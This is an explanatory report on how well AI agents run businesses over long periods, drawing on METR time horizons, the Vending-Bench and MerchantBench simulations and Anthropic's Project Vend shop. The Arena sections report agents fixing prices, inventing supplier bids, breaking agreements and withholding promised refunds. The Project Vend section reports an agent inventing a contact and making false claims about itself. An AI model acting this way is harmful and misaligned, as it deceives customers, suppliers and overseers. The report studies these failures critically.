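# The evidence on whether AI agents can run a business or a cyber operation on their own

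## The claims and how to test them

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool (such as a web browser, payment card or programming environment) and reading the result. The software around the model, called a scaffold, gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes other agents to work with. Several companies expect such agents to run whole businesses soon, with nobody directing each step. People have already tried agents on simulated companies, vending machines and shops, and attackers have used them on other people's computer networks.

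The scaffold affects results but is easy to overlook. METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI models can do, found that two of five models scored significantly lower after it moved the same tasks to different testing software. A claim about what "the model" did is therefore about the model and its scaffold together, and if a company improves the scaffold halfway through a trial, it has tested two different systems.

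Most of the ambitious claims also rely on the phrase "end to end". An agent works end to end when it covers every stage from the goal to the final result, including recovery from its own errors. If an agent sets prices, answers customers and places orders, but a person fixes the orders that go wrong, nobody has yet seen the agent run the shop end to end.

### Who claims what

On 9 July 2024, OpenAI showed its employees a scale of five levels of AI, according to PYMNTS, which cited a Bloomberg report published two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the levels, from lowest to highest, as chatbots, "reasoners" with human-level problem-solving, agents that can take actions, innovators that aid in invention, and organizations, defined as "AI that can do the work of an organization". OpenAI placed itself at the first level and close to the second. The third level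 meant systems that spend several days acting for a user. This scale is separate from OpenAI's cyber risk levels. OpenAI's definition of the fifth level doesn't include a test, and it is hard to see what the test would be, since organizations range from corner shops to airlines.

If AI could do the work of an organization anywhere, OpenAI's own research department would be a likely place to find it, but the company's more recent figures fall well short of that. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's November report on coding agents inside the company, estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished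 models. The company concluded that "humans are still central to AI development".

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has put AI managers in charge of a store and a café, goes further. "Our vision is to automate everything, every part of the organization," its co-founder Lukas Petersson said on a podcast that Observer quoted in May 2026. He added that the parts that fail are useful because they show how far off a fully automated business is. A month later, in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he told Fortune that agents already run real businesses without a single human decision-maker. He estimated that full replacement was zero years away for a vending machine company, about two for something like Walmart and about five for health care. His claim about existing businesses doesn't count the people who make the coffee and stack the shelves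 as decision-makers.

In 2025 the consultancy BCG described the most complete version of the idea, an AI-only firm with no employees, run by a network of specialised agents under an AI chief executive. Its example is an insurer with no underwriters that charges half the usual premium. BCG intends the scenario to make executives think. It says that no such firm exists and that it does not know whether one will arrive in five years or in 15. It also expects human founders to set the firm's mission and to carry the legal responsibility, because no jurisdiction treats an AI as a legal person.

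BCG is more cautious about factories. It expects AI-only firms to appear first in software development, algorithmic trading and digital marketing, where little of the work is physical. In manufacturing, it expects agents to make the decisions and people or semi-autonomous robots to do the physical work. Robots still lack the dexterity and adaptive judgment for many non-repetitive jobs, and many of the links between AI agents and machines depend on prewritten scripts. The manufacturing forecast is a claim about management, and a test of it has to look at who deals with a machine when it jams.

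### Four kinds of evidence

In a simulation, the agent runs an invented business or attacks an invented network, and software simulates the customers or the machines. Researchers can repeat the run as often as their budget allows, start every model from the same position and keep score. This makes simulation good for ranking models and for seeing how they behave over thousands of actions. Researchers learn little from it about real customers, because the simulated ones do only what the designers thought of. An agent can also score well by exploiting a gap in the rules that no real supplier would leave open.

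A controlled test sets a bounded task with a clear criterion of success, ideally one that people have attempted under the same conditions. (Controlled tests overlap with simulations, because a cyber range, which is an isolated simulated network, often hosts them.) METR's tests are the best-known example. This control makes the tasks tidier than real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of the ways its tasks differ from real ones: a computer scores them, no other agents take part, few require the agent to economise on a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. Running a shop differs from the tests on every one of these points, as does attacking a network with a defender. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

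A field trial exposes the agent to real customers, money and laws, and to problems that nobody thought to simulate. But it usually happens only once, without a similar shop run by a human for comparison, and staff who want it to succeed are on hand to help. Whether it counts as a success can also depend on which evidence is considered. Ahead of a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune journalists sent purchase requests to Vendo, an Andon Labs agent, and tried to trick it. According to Lichtenberg, Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, but it also lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they had not been. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived in time. The trial looks like a success if judged only by the delivery, but the errors in Vendo's notes are a reason to hesitate before using it for the next conference.

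Incident reports describe real events, such as a break-in at a company. Unlike the other evidence, they can show that an agent has acted against a target that never agreed to take part. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because attempts that fail early are seldom reported and so the number of attempts is unknown. The writer is often the company whose model did the damage, the victim, or a firm that sells security, and outsiders can rarely check the logs.

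### Five questions for any case

1. Who chose the goal? An agent that picks its own line of business, or its own target, has done more than one that receives a brief. Even BCG's firm without employees has founders who decide what it is for.
2. Which steps did people do? The count should include physical work, signatures, bank accounts and everything that somebody set up before the start.
3. How often did they intervene? A human intervention is any point after the start at which a person approves, corrects, rescues or replaces the agent's work. The number alone can mislead. Fifty routine approvals may matter less than one rescue, if the run would have ended there.
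4. Was the setting real, and did anyone in it resist? Customers haggle and lie, and defenders cut off an intruder they have noticed. A passive setting flatters the agent.
5. How did the result compare with a baseline, and over how many attempts? A baseline is the result against which one judges the agent's, such as that of a person doing the same job. Petersson says of the office vending machine that he does not think humans could do much better, but without a human running the same machine that is an impression. As for attempts, an agent that fails half the time will still produce a flawless first run half the time.

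The Vendo trial has mixed results on these questions. People set the goal, the setting was real, and the journalists resisted fairly hard. The trial was also a single attempt with no human buyer for comparison, and Lichtenberg does not report how many interventions there were.

### Why long tasks are hard

Running a business takes thousands of actions, and small error rates compound. Suppose that a job has 100 steps, that the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and that one failure spoils the whole. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that a slip at one makes a slip at the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

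0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps and any unrepaired error ruins the job, it will complete a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it notices and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of success rises to about 90% (0.999^100).

| Steps in the job | 99% per step, no repair | 99% per step, nine errors in ten repaired |
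|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Repairing errors at that rate lets an agent complete a job about ten times as long with the same odds of success, though the problem returns in full at 1,000 steps. This is why the definition of "end to end" should include recovery from errors. METR's observations are consistent with this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps. The abstract of METR's research paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in the length of tasks models can complete primarily to greater reliability and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

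The independence assumption is false, though, and it fails in more than one direction.

Some tasks are beyond a given agent, whatever its average success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually runs each task six times. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would succeed all six times on about one task in 64, far fewer than a third. For a business, this means that repetition will not average out an agent's weaknesses, so an agent that cannot handle a tax form will fail at it every quarter.

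One error can also cause others. Once Vendo had recorded an unbought item as bought, every later step that relied on that note started from a false premise. An agent can only fix a mistake it notices, and it will miss the mistake if the blind spot that caused it also affects the check. In such cases, the simple calculation overestimates the agent's chance of success.

Multiplying the success rates of each step underestimates an agent's chances in the many jobs that do not need every step to succeed. A shop that sets a bad price loses some margin but can correct it the next day. For an intruder, more attempts can even raise the chance of success. If any one of 100 independent attempts is enough, and each has a 1% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This holds only if no defender reacts to the failed attempts, which is one reason to ask whether anyone resisted.

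### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how long a task an agent can manage. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. METR times skilled professionals on most of its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and estimates how long the others would take. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that gives the chance of success for each length of task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way.

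METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model can complete half the time, not how long an agent can keep working by itself. An agent can work for 30 hours on a task that a person would finish in two, or on one that it never finishes. The two measures are easy to confuse. BCG wrote that the "task length" limit had grown from just over an hour to more than 30 hours by September 2025. It based this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic that could stay on a task for that long. METR's estimate of the same model's 50% horizon, on its older set of tasks, was 122 minutes.

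The choice between a 50% and an 80% success rate matters more than it appears from the charts. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and alarm spread online. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar and is not evidence of reliable performance. At 80% the same model's horizon was about 4 hours, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. If tasks are made up of equal steps, each with the same independent chance of failure, the 80% horizon would be just under a third of the 50% horizon, or about 5 hours, so compounding errors would produce a drop of roughly this size. On the same assumption, a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies a horizon of about 14 minutes at 99%, a rate at which one might leave an AI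 to run a business alone. Nobody has measured the 99% horizon, which METR explains would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks behind the May figure. Finding where a model starts to fail requires enough tasks that it fails, and few of METR's were long enough. Of the 228 tasks, 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

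Two re-analyses of METR's chart show that the speed of AI progress is better established than any single model's time horizon, which is what a claim about running a company today depends on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how uncertainty in the human task times affects the results. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

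METR has since updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment, such as designing a new evaluation or scoring philosophical arguments. Much of management also requires judgment.

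How far the horizons apply to real workplaces is disputed. From OpenAI's and Google's internal data, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment in the agents' favour for ambiguous or impossible requests. He finds that forecasters' horizons for current models are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one, but those horizons are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability and are less certain than the workplace figures. The 4-hour horizon for Mythos Preview is 15 and 27 times longer than the OpenAI and Google figures. Part of that gap arises because METR measures tasks by the time a capable newcomer needs, and by an estimate Naam cites, an expert in the field may need as little as a tenth of that time. Newer models should have longer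 horizons than Mythos Preview, however, so some gap very probably remains, and it counts against the companies' claims.

METR also doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. Much of running a shop is like that, since today's customer email may have nothing to do with last month's. A year in business is a long task because stock, cash and promises to suppliers carry over from one day to the next. Keeping these consistent over thousands of actions is called long-term coherence, and a model has to do it with a limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once.

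## Simulated businesses run for a year

Since early 2025, researchers have had AI agents run simulated businesses for months of simulated time, without human intervention after the start, to measure long-term coherence. An agent that writes a good email to a supplier may still forget, 200 emails later, that it has already paid him, and that kind of mistake wouldn't show up in a test that lasts an afternoon.

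### The first Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), by the founders of Andon Labs, simulates a business in which each step is easy. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day to operate one vending machine. It could search the web, send and read email, and check its stock and bank balance. For physical jobs, it wrote instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human helper or a robot and could fill the machine, collect the cash and set the prices. Each action moved the simulated clock forward by five minutes to five hours.

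In most experiments, the model could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of one). To keep anything older, it had to save it in notes or a database and look it up again. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the fee ten days in a row.

The suppliers and customers were simulated. When the agent wrote to real wholesalers, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the replies using facts about each company from the web. A formula calculated each day's sales from the prices, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, plus random noise. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold goods at their wholesale price.

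Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with an average of $2,218 over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini followed with $907. One person with no prior knowledge of the task used the same tools through a chat window for five hours and finished with $844. This is a weak baseline because it rests on a single participant and covers only 67 simulated days, while o3-mini reached day 222. Backlund and Petersson expect people to be much steadier than models, but they base this largely on the participant's own opinion that bankruptcy would be very unlikely.

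The models performed inconsistently from run to run. Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run and increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Every model had at least one run in which its behavior broke down.

Most of these breakdowns began when a supplier's confirmation email gave an expected delivery date and the agent treated the goods as delivered on the morning of that date. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the second agent reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. A person would have waited a few hours or checked again, but in its shortest run Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving the account, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. An o3-mini agent made the same mistake, then began typing its commands as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked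 its stock once, too early, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

There is little evidence that the models failed because their memory filled up. Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after its 30,000-token memory was full. Across nine models, a small sample, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. The agents' problem was that they didn't routinely check whether their beliefs about the stockroom were correct.

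### Vending-Bench 2 and the $63,000 question

In November 2025 Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version in which the agent runs the vending machine for a full simulated year. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, and it has to find suppliers on the web and negotiate with them by email. Some suppliers are dishonest. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a web summary of the benchmark, they may demand unreasonable prices or advertise one deal and supply a worse one, and the agent cannot reverse a payment. Deliveries can be late or never arrive. Sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather, and some customers ask for refunds.

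The score is the bank balance on the last day, averaged over five runs. Unsold goods no longer count, so an agent lowers its score if it buys stock too late in the year to sell. One run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

The table shows how the best score has risen. The Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 figures come from Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), an article on a fan site. The others come from Andon Labs' leaderboard as of 23 September 2026. The last column compares each score with the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn.

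| Model | Company | Reported by | Mean final balance | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 2025 | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | May 2026 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 | $11,182 | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September 2026 | $15,515 | 25% |

The best score nearly tripled in ten months, but newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 earned much less than its predecessors, including Opus 4.7. Opus 5 then broke Opus 4.7's record by only $245. That may well have been luck, because the leaderboard lists margins of ±$2,094 for one model and ±$1,181 for the other. Astra's lead of more than $4,300 over Opus 5 is harder to attribute to chance.

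The $63,000 figure is an estimate, though it is easy to mistake for a result a person achieved. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a description by a research institute that tracks AI progress, presents it as what "a strong human strategy" could reach and adds that even the top models capture "only a small fraction of skilled-human performance". Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, which comes to $62,212, and gave the total as roughly $63,000. The remaining 63 days are presumably spent finding suppliers and building up stock.

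The people who made this estimate also built the simulator, so they know how its customers respond to prices, which a new shopkeeper wouldn't. The estimate is a fair guide to how much money the agents leave unearned, but it doesn't show whether Astra runs the machine better or worse than a competent person would. The single human run doesn't show this either, because it used the older version, with different rules and a shorter period.

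### Cartels, invented bids and unpaid refunds

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. They know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs each machine. According to TechFeed, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won a round in July 2026 with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 (about $7,000) and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (about $3,200).

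Sol's methods were underhanded. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account, in which all three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. This made its machine the cheapest in the building and reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from other suppliers, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It links this conduct to the record balance of $11,182, which it says Opus 5 reached in the competitive test. TechFeed reports that figure as the average for the solo test, which matches the leaderboard. Opus 5 came second in the competitive Arena round. Anthropic had just announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate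 of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

Opus 4.6 had already treated customers badly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the agent promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". The agent also fixed the price of bottled water with a rival.

The most detailed account of such conduct is Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). It covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 started every price agreement. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In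 its reasoning it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

Five runs is a small sample, but the pattern held in Andon Labs' other internal simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. Part of the difference arose because Fable 5 wrote about six times as many emails to other agents, but it also tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email.

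A score in money would encourage all this. The benchmark instructs the agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year, and a refund lowers that balance by its full amount. In a real shop, a refund may also bring a customer back or keep a complaint out of court, but in a simulation these benefits count only if the designers have programmed them and they arrive before the last day. Similarly, a discount won by lying to a supplier is immediate, while the damage to a reputation takes years and needs suppliers who talk to one another. No competition authority reads the agents' emails. The Arena has a channel for complaints to management, but management did not step in.

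Whether dishonesty produced the high scores is less clear. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 dropped the deceptive and power-seeking conduct of earlier Opus models, though it still joined cartels, and that its earnings fell sharply. This suggests that dishonesty had helped, but Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8 coped poorly with adversarial agents, and being fooled by dishonest suppliers would also lower its earnings. The Arena results suggest that dishonesty did not help. GPT-5.5 refused every cartel and won, Opus 4.8 joined when asked and came second, and Fable 5, which had proposed them all, came last. The scoring does not penalise dishonesty, which must have raised earnings in some cases, but a model can do well without it.

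These results may also be a poor forecast of how agents will treat real customers, because Fable 5 often identified its situation as a simulation. At one point it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that behaves badly for this reason might behave better in a real shop, if it can tell that the shop is real. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to induce it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect more than misconduct that does serious harm, and warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

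### An online store and three human shopkeepers

A proper comparison with people requires a different simulation. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run an online store for 365 simulated days. The store's catalogue consists of 98,843 real product records from Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, 1688, each with a year of actual daily demand.

The store keeps no stock. When a customer orders, the store immediately buys the item from the supplier, but it receives the customer's money only up to a week after delivery. A sudden surge in orders can therefore use up its cash. Suppliers raise prices, withdraw products or ship late. Customers cancel, return items or leave bad reviews, which lower the store's rating and reduce demand for everything else it sells. An agent therefore learns that a product was a poor choice only well after selling a number of units.

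The agent can act every 12 simulated hours and has 26 tools for jobs such as searching the catalogue, changing prices and checking orders. It begins with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan, and may list up to 50 products. Each model ran three times in each of two scaffolds, ReAct and Hermes, for 48 runs in total. ReAct is a minimal loop around the model, while Hermes adds code execution, planning tools and a more elaborate memory.

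The three human participants had never run an online shop. Each ran the store once, through a dashboard, over five calendar days. Shi and colleagues also wrote a simple program that checks the store daily, removes products that have stopped selling or have supplier trouble, and replaces them using the daily market report. The table gives average results for these baselines and some of the agents. "Lowest activity" is the share of decision points at which the operator took any action during its least active 30 days.

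| Operator | Final net assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Lowest activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Hermes | 35,560 | 1,808 | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Simple program | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% |
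| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20,660 | 925 | 44.5% | 11.1% |

The best combination of model and scaffold earned 27.3% as much as the beginners. Six of the 16 combinations did worse than the simple program.

Seven of the 13 authors work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, so Qwen3.7-Max's first place deserves extra scrutiny. It depends on the scaffold, since the same model finished below the simple program in ReAct, and even in Hermes its three runs differed widely. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best average over both scaffolds. There is less reason to distrust the gap between agents and people on this account, because it favors no company. The human results come from only three participants, although professional merchants would presumably have widened the gap.

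Fines and bad orders explain little of the gap in earnings between the people and the models. The people paid over 5,600 yuan in fines, while the best Qwen combination paid about 1,300. The people also earned less per order, roughly 23 yuan against 29, but they sold almost five times as much. Both kept their 50 product places nearly full, so the difference lay largely in which products they chose. In June, the average product in the human-run stores was in higher demand than 56% of the catalogue, and by December and January that figure had passed 80%, because the participants kept following the seasons. They also moved into more expensive goods as their cash grew, and went back to cheap ones when an experiment failed. Several of the models stayed in much the same price range all year.

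When a popular product drew complaints, the participants removed it and looked for a similar one to keep the customers who wanted it. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes replaced such products too. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, left them as they were even after refunds.

Many agents also acted less often as the year went on. Qwen3.7-Max in ReAct acted at 68% of its decision points in the first quarter and 23% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 concluded on day 104 that the store could not recover, then did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points. Opus 4.8 cut its range from 47 products to three because it believed that removing weak products would send more customers to the others, an effect that does not exist in the simulator. Another agent got the date of the final day wrong and stopped restocking with 83 days to go. These mistakes were less dramatic than an email to the FBI, but like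 the breakdowns of 2025, they happened because an agent wrote down something false about its situation and then acted on it for weeks.

Shi and colleagues divide long-term coherence into operational coherence, which means continuing to look after the store, and strategic coherence, which means continuing to pursue the goal and changing the plan when the evidence changes. GPT-5.6 Sol in ReAct was active almost without a break for the whole year, made nearly as many tool calls as the people did, and got similar results every time, but it still ended with less than a fifth of their assets. An agent can therefore look after a store consistently for a year and still run it poorly, and more consistency would not fix that.

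### Business skill or familiarity with the simulator

Some of the improvement on Vending-Bench 2 must be real, in that the top agents no longer have runs that fail completely. The leaderboard lists Astra's average as $15,515 ± $1,074. If one of its five runs had sold nothing, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run did in 2025, that margin would be several times larger.

It is harder to tell how far the extra money reflects business skill. *AutoVend* (2026) surveys these simulations, which now include supermarkets and cross-border shops, and points out that a final balance does little to explain why an agent succeeded or failed. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) therefore scored 18 models on six separate capabilities as well as on their assets after a year of running an online shop. No model was strong on all seven measures.

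Every simulator also has quirks that an agent can profit from learning. In the first Vending-Bench, goods arrived later in the day than the agent's morning check. A model that learns this avoids the most common cause of disaster without learning anything about trade. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' emails, so an agent could also do well in negotiations by learning what persuades a language model, which may not persuade a real wholesaler. E-Commerce Bench addresses this by using fixed rules to decide every price and concession, and a language model only to word the decision. Conversely, some mistakes in a simulator might be more reasonable in a real business. Opus 4.8's theory about removing weak products was wrong in MerchantBench, where demand for each listing is independent, but shoppers in a real store do sometimes switch to the remaining products.

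Vending-Bench 2 has been public since November 2025, and AI companies have good commercial reasons to train their models on simulated shops. Such training would raise a model's score without making it any better at dealing with unfamiliar suppliers. The best check is whether a model that does well in one simulator also does well in another, and the evidence so far is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol is near the top on both Vending-Bench 2 and MerchantBench. But Opus 4.8, whose Vending-Bench 2 score was disappointing, came second among the eight models in MerchantBench's simpler scaffold. The rising scores probably reflect both better bookkeeping, which would be useful anywhere, and some knowledge of how the simulators work, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

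Even a perfect score would leave much of the work of running a business untested. In the first Vending-Bench, the clock moved only when the agent acted, so customers never had to wait while it wrote to a supplier. Handling many demands at once seems to matter a good deal in practice. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that Andon Labs' purchasing agent Vendo is "really good" with a single task but becomes overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things in parallel. In the simulation, the second agent that fills the machine is also always available, and the shopkeeper needs no lease or tax return. By the time of Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven real machines in the offices of AI and related firms. The agents made the business decisions, and Andon Labs' staff could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. One of the machines was at Anthropic,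 which saw a small real shop as the logical next step after the simulation.

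## Anthropic's office shop

Project Vend is a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office run by an agent built on the company's Claude models. It opened in March 2025, and Anthropic has reported on two phases of it. One agent lost money in the first phase, and several agents with better tools began to make a profit in the second. Andon Labs built the system and kept the shelves stocked in both phases.

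### The first month

The first phase lasted from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. It had no locks, so the agent could not tell whether anyone was stealing. Andon Labs' founders told the podcast Latent Space in June 2026 that they built the first version in about three days because they reused nearly all the code of Vending-Bench and replaced the simulated sales with real ones. They expected the agent to study which snacks sold well, but customers asked it for odd things on Slack, the office chat application.

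The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Claudius was told that it owned a vending machine, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, according to the instructions excerpted in *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on this phase. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. As in the simulation, it could search the web and had to keep notes of anything that would not fit in its context window.

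Andon Labs' staff did the physical work and charged Claudius by the hour. They also played the wholesaler. Claudius's email tool could not send real emails, so its messages to suppliers went to Andon Labs, which Claudius was not told. Claudius found products on the web, and people placed the orders. Vedomosti reports that the researchers kept Claudius away from suppliers as a precaution, and that it tried several times to make deals that would have been illegal in the United States.

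The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month, according to AI Central's newsletter article *AI Runs the Store*. The steepest drop came from tungsten cubes. An employee had jokingly asked for a cube of the metal, which is about as dense as gold, and colleagues wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without any research, then bought a large batch and sold it at a loss. The designers share the blame, because the inventory system did not show what each item had cost.

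Claudius was also easy to talk into discounts. One employee questioned offering Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It charged $3 for a Coke Zero that staff could get for free from the fridge next to the shop. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it told customers to send their money to a made-up account on the payment service Venmo.

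The AI agent did some parts of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one, and refused requests for harmful goods.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee named Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees replied that a language model cannot wear clothes, it sent several alarmed emails to Anthropic's security team. It recovered after noticing that the date was 1 April. Its notes recorded an imaginary meeting at which security said that somebody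 had altered it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.

Anthropic does not know what triggered this behavior. Claudius had discovered some real deceptions in its setup, such as that its "email" to customers was actually Slack, but these do little to explain its claim about wearing a blazer. The company concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that better tools and instructions could fix most of its failures.

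### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on phase two, describes how the company tested that diagnosis. Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, rewrote its instructions, and expanded to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. It did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation.

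Several of the new tools dealt with particular mistakes from phase one. Customer-records software let Claudius look up its customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries instead of relying on its notes. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. A web browser let Claudius compare prices and delivery times on suppliers' own sites. Claudius could also create payment links to collect money before ordering, which protected it from customers who asked for something expensive and never paid. Anthropic gives no separate figure for any tool's effect.

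In phase two, Anthropic also instructed Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering requests for new products. In phase one, it had answered these requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Prices and waiting times increased in phase two, but both were more realistic.

A second agent, Clothius, took over designing and ordering custom merchandise. Its branded stress balls were the most popular custom product and earned a margin of more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, whose figures are read from Anthropic's charts. Hats with the shop's own name sold at a loss of 50%. Even some of the tungsten cubes became profitable, though this got much easier once Andon Labs bought a laser engraving machine and no longer had to pay others to add logos.

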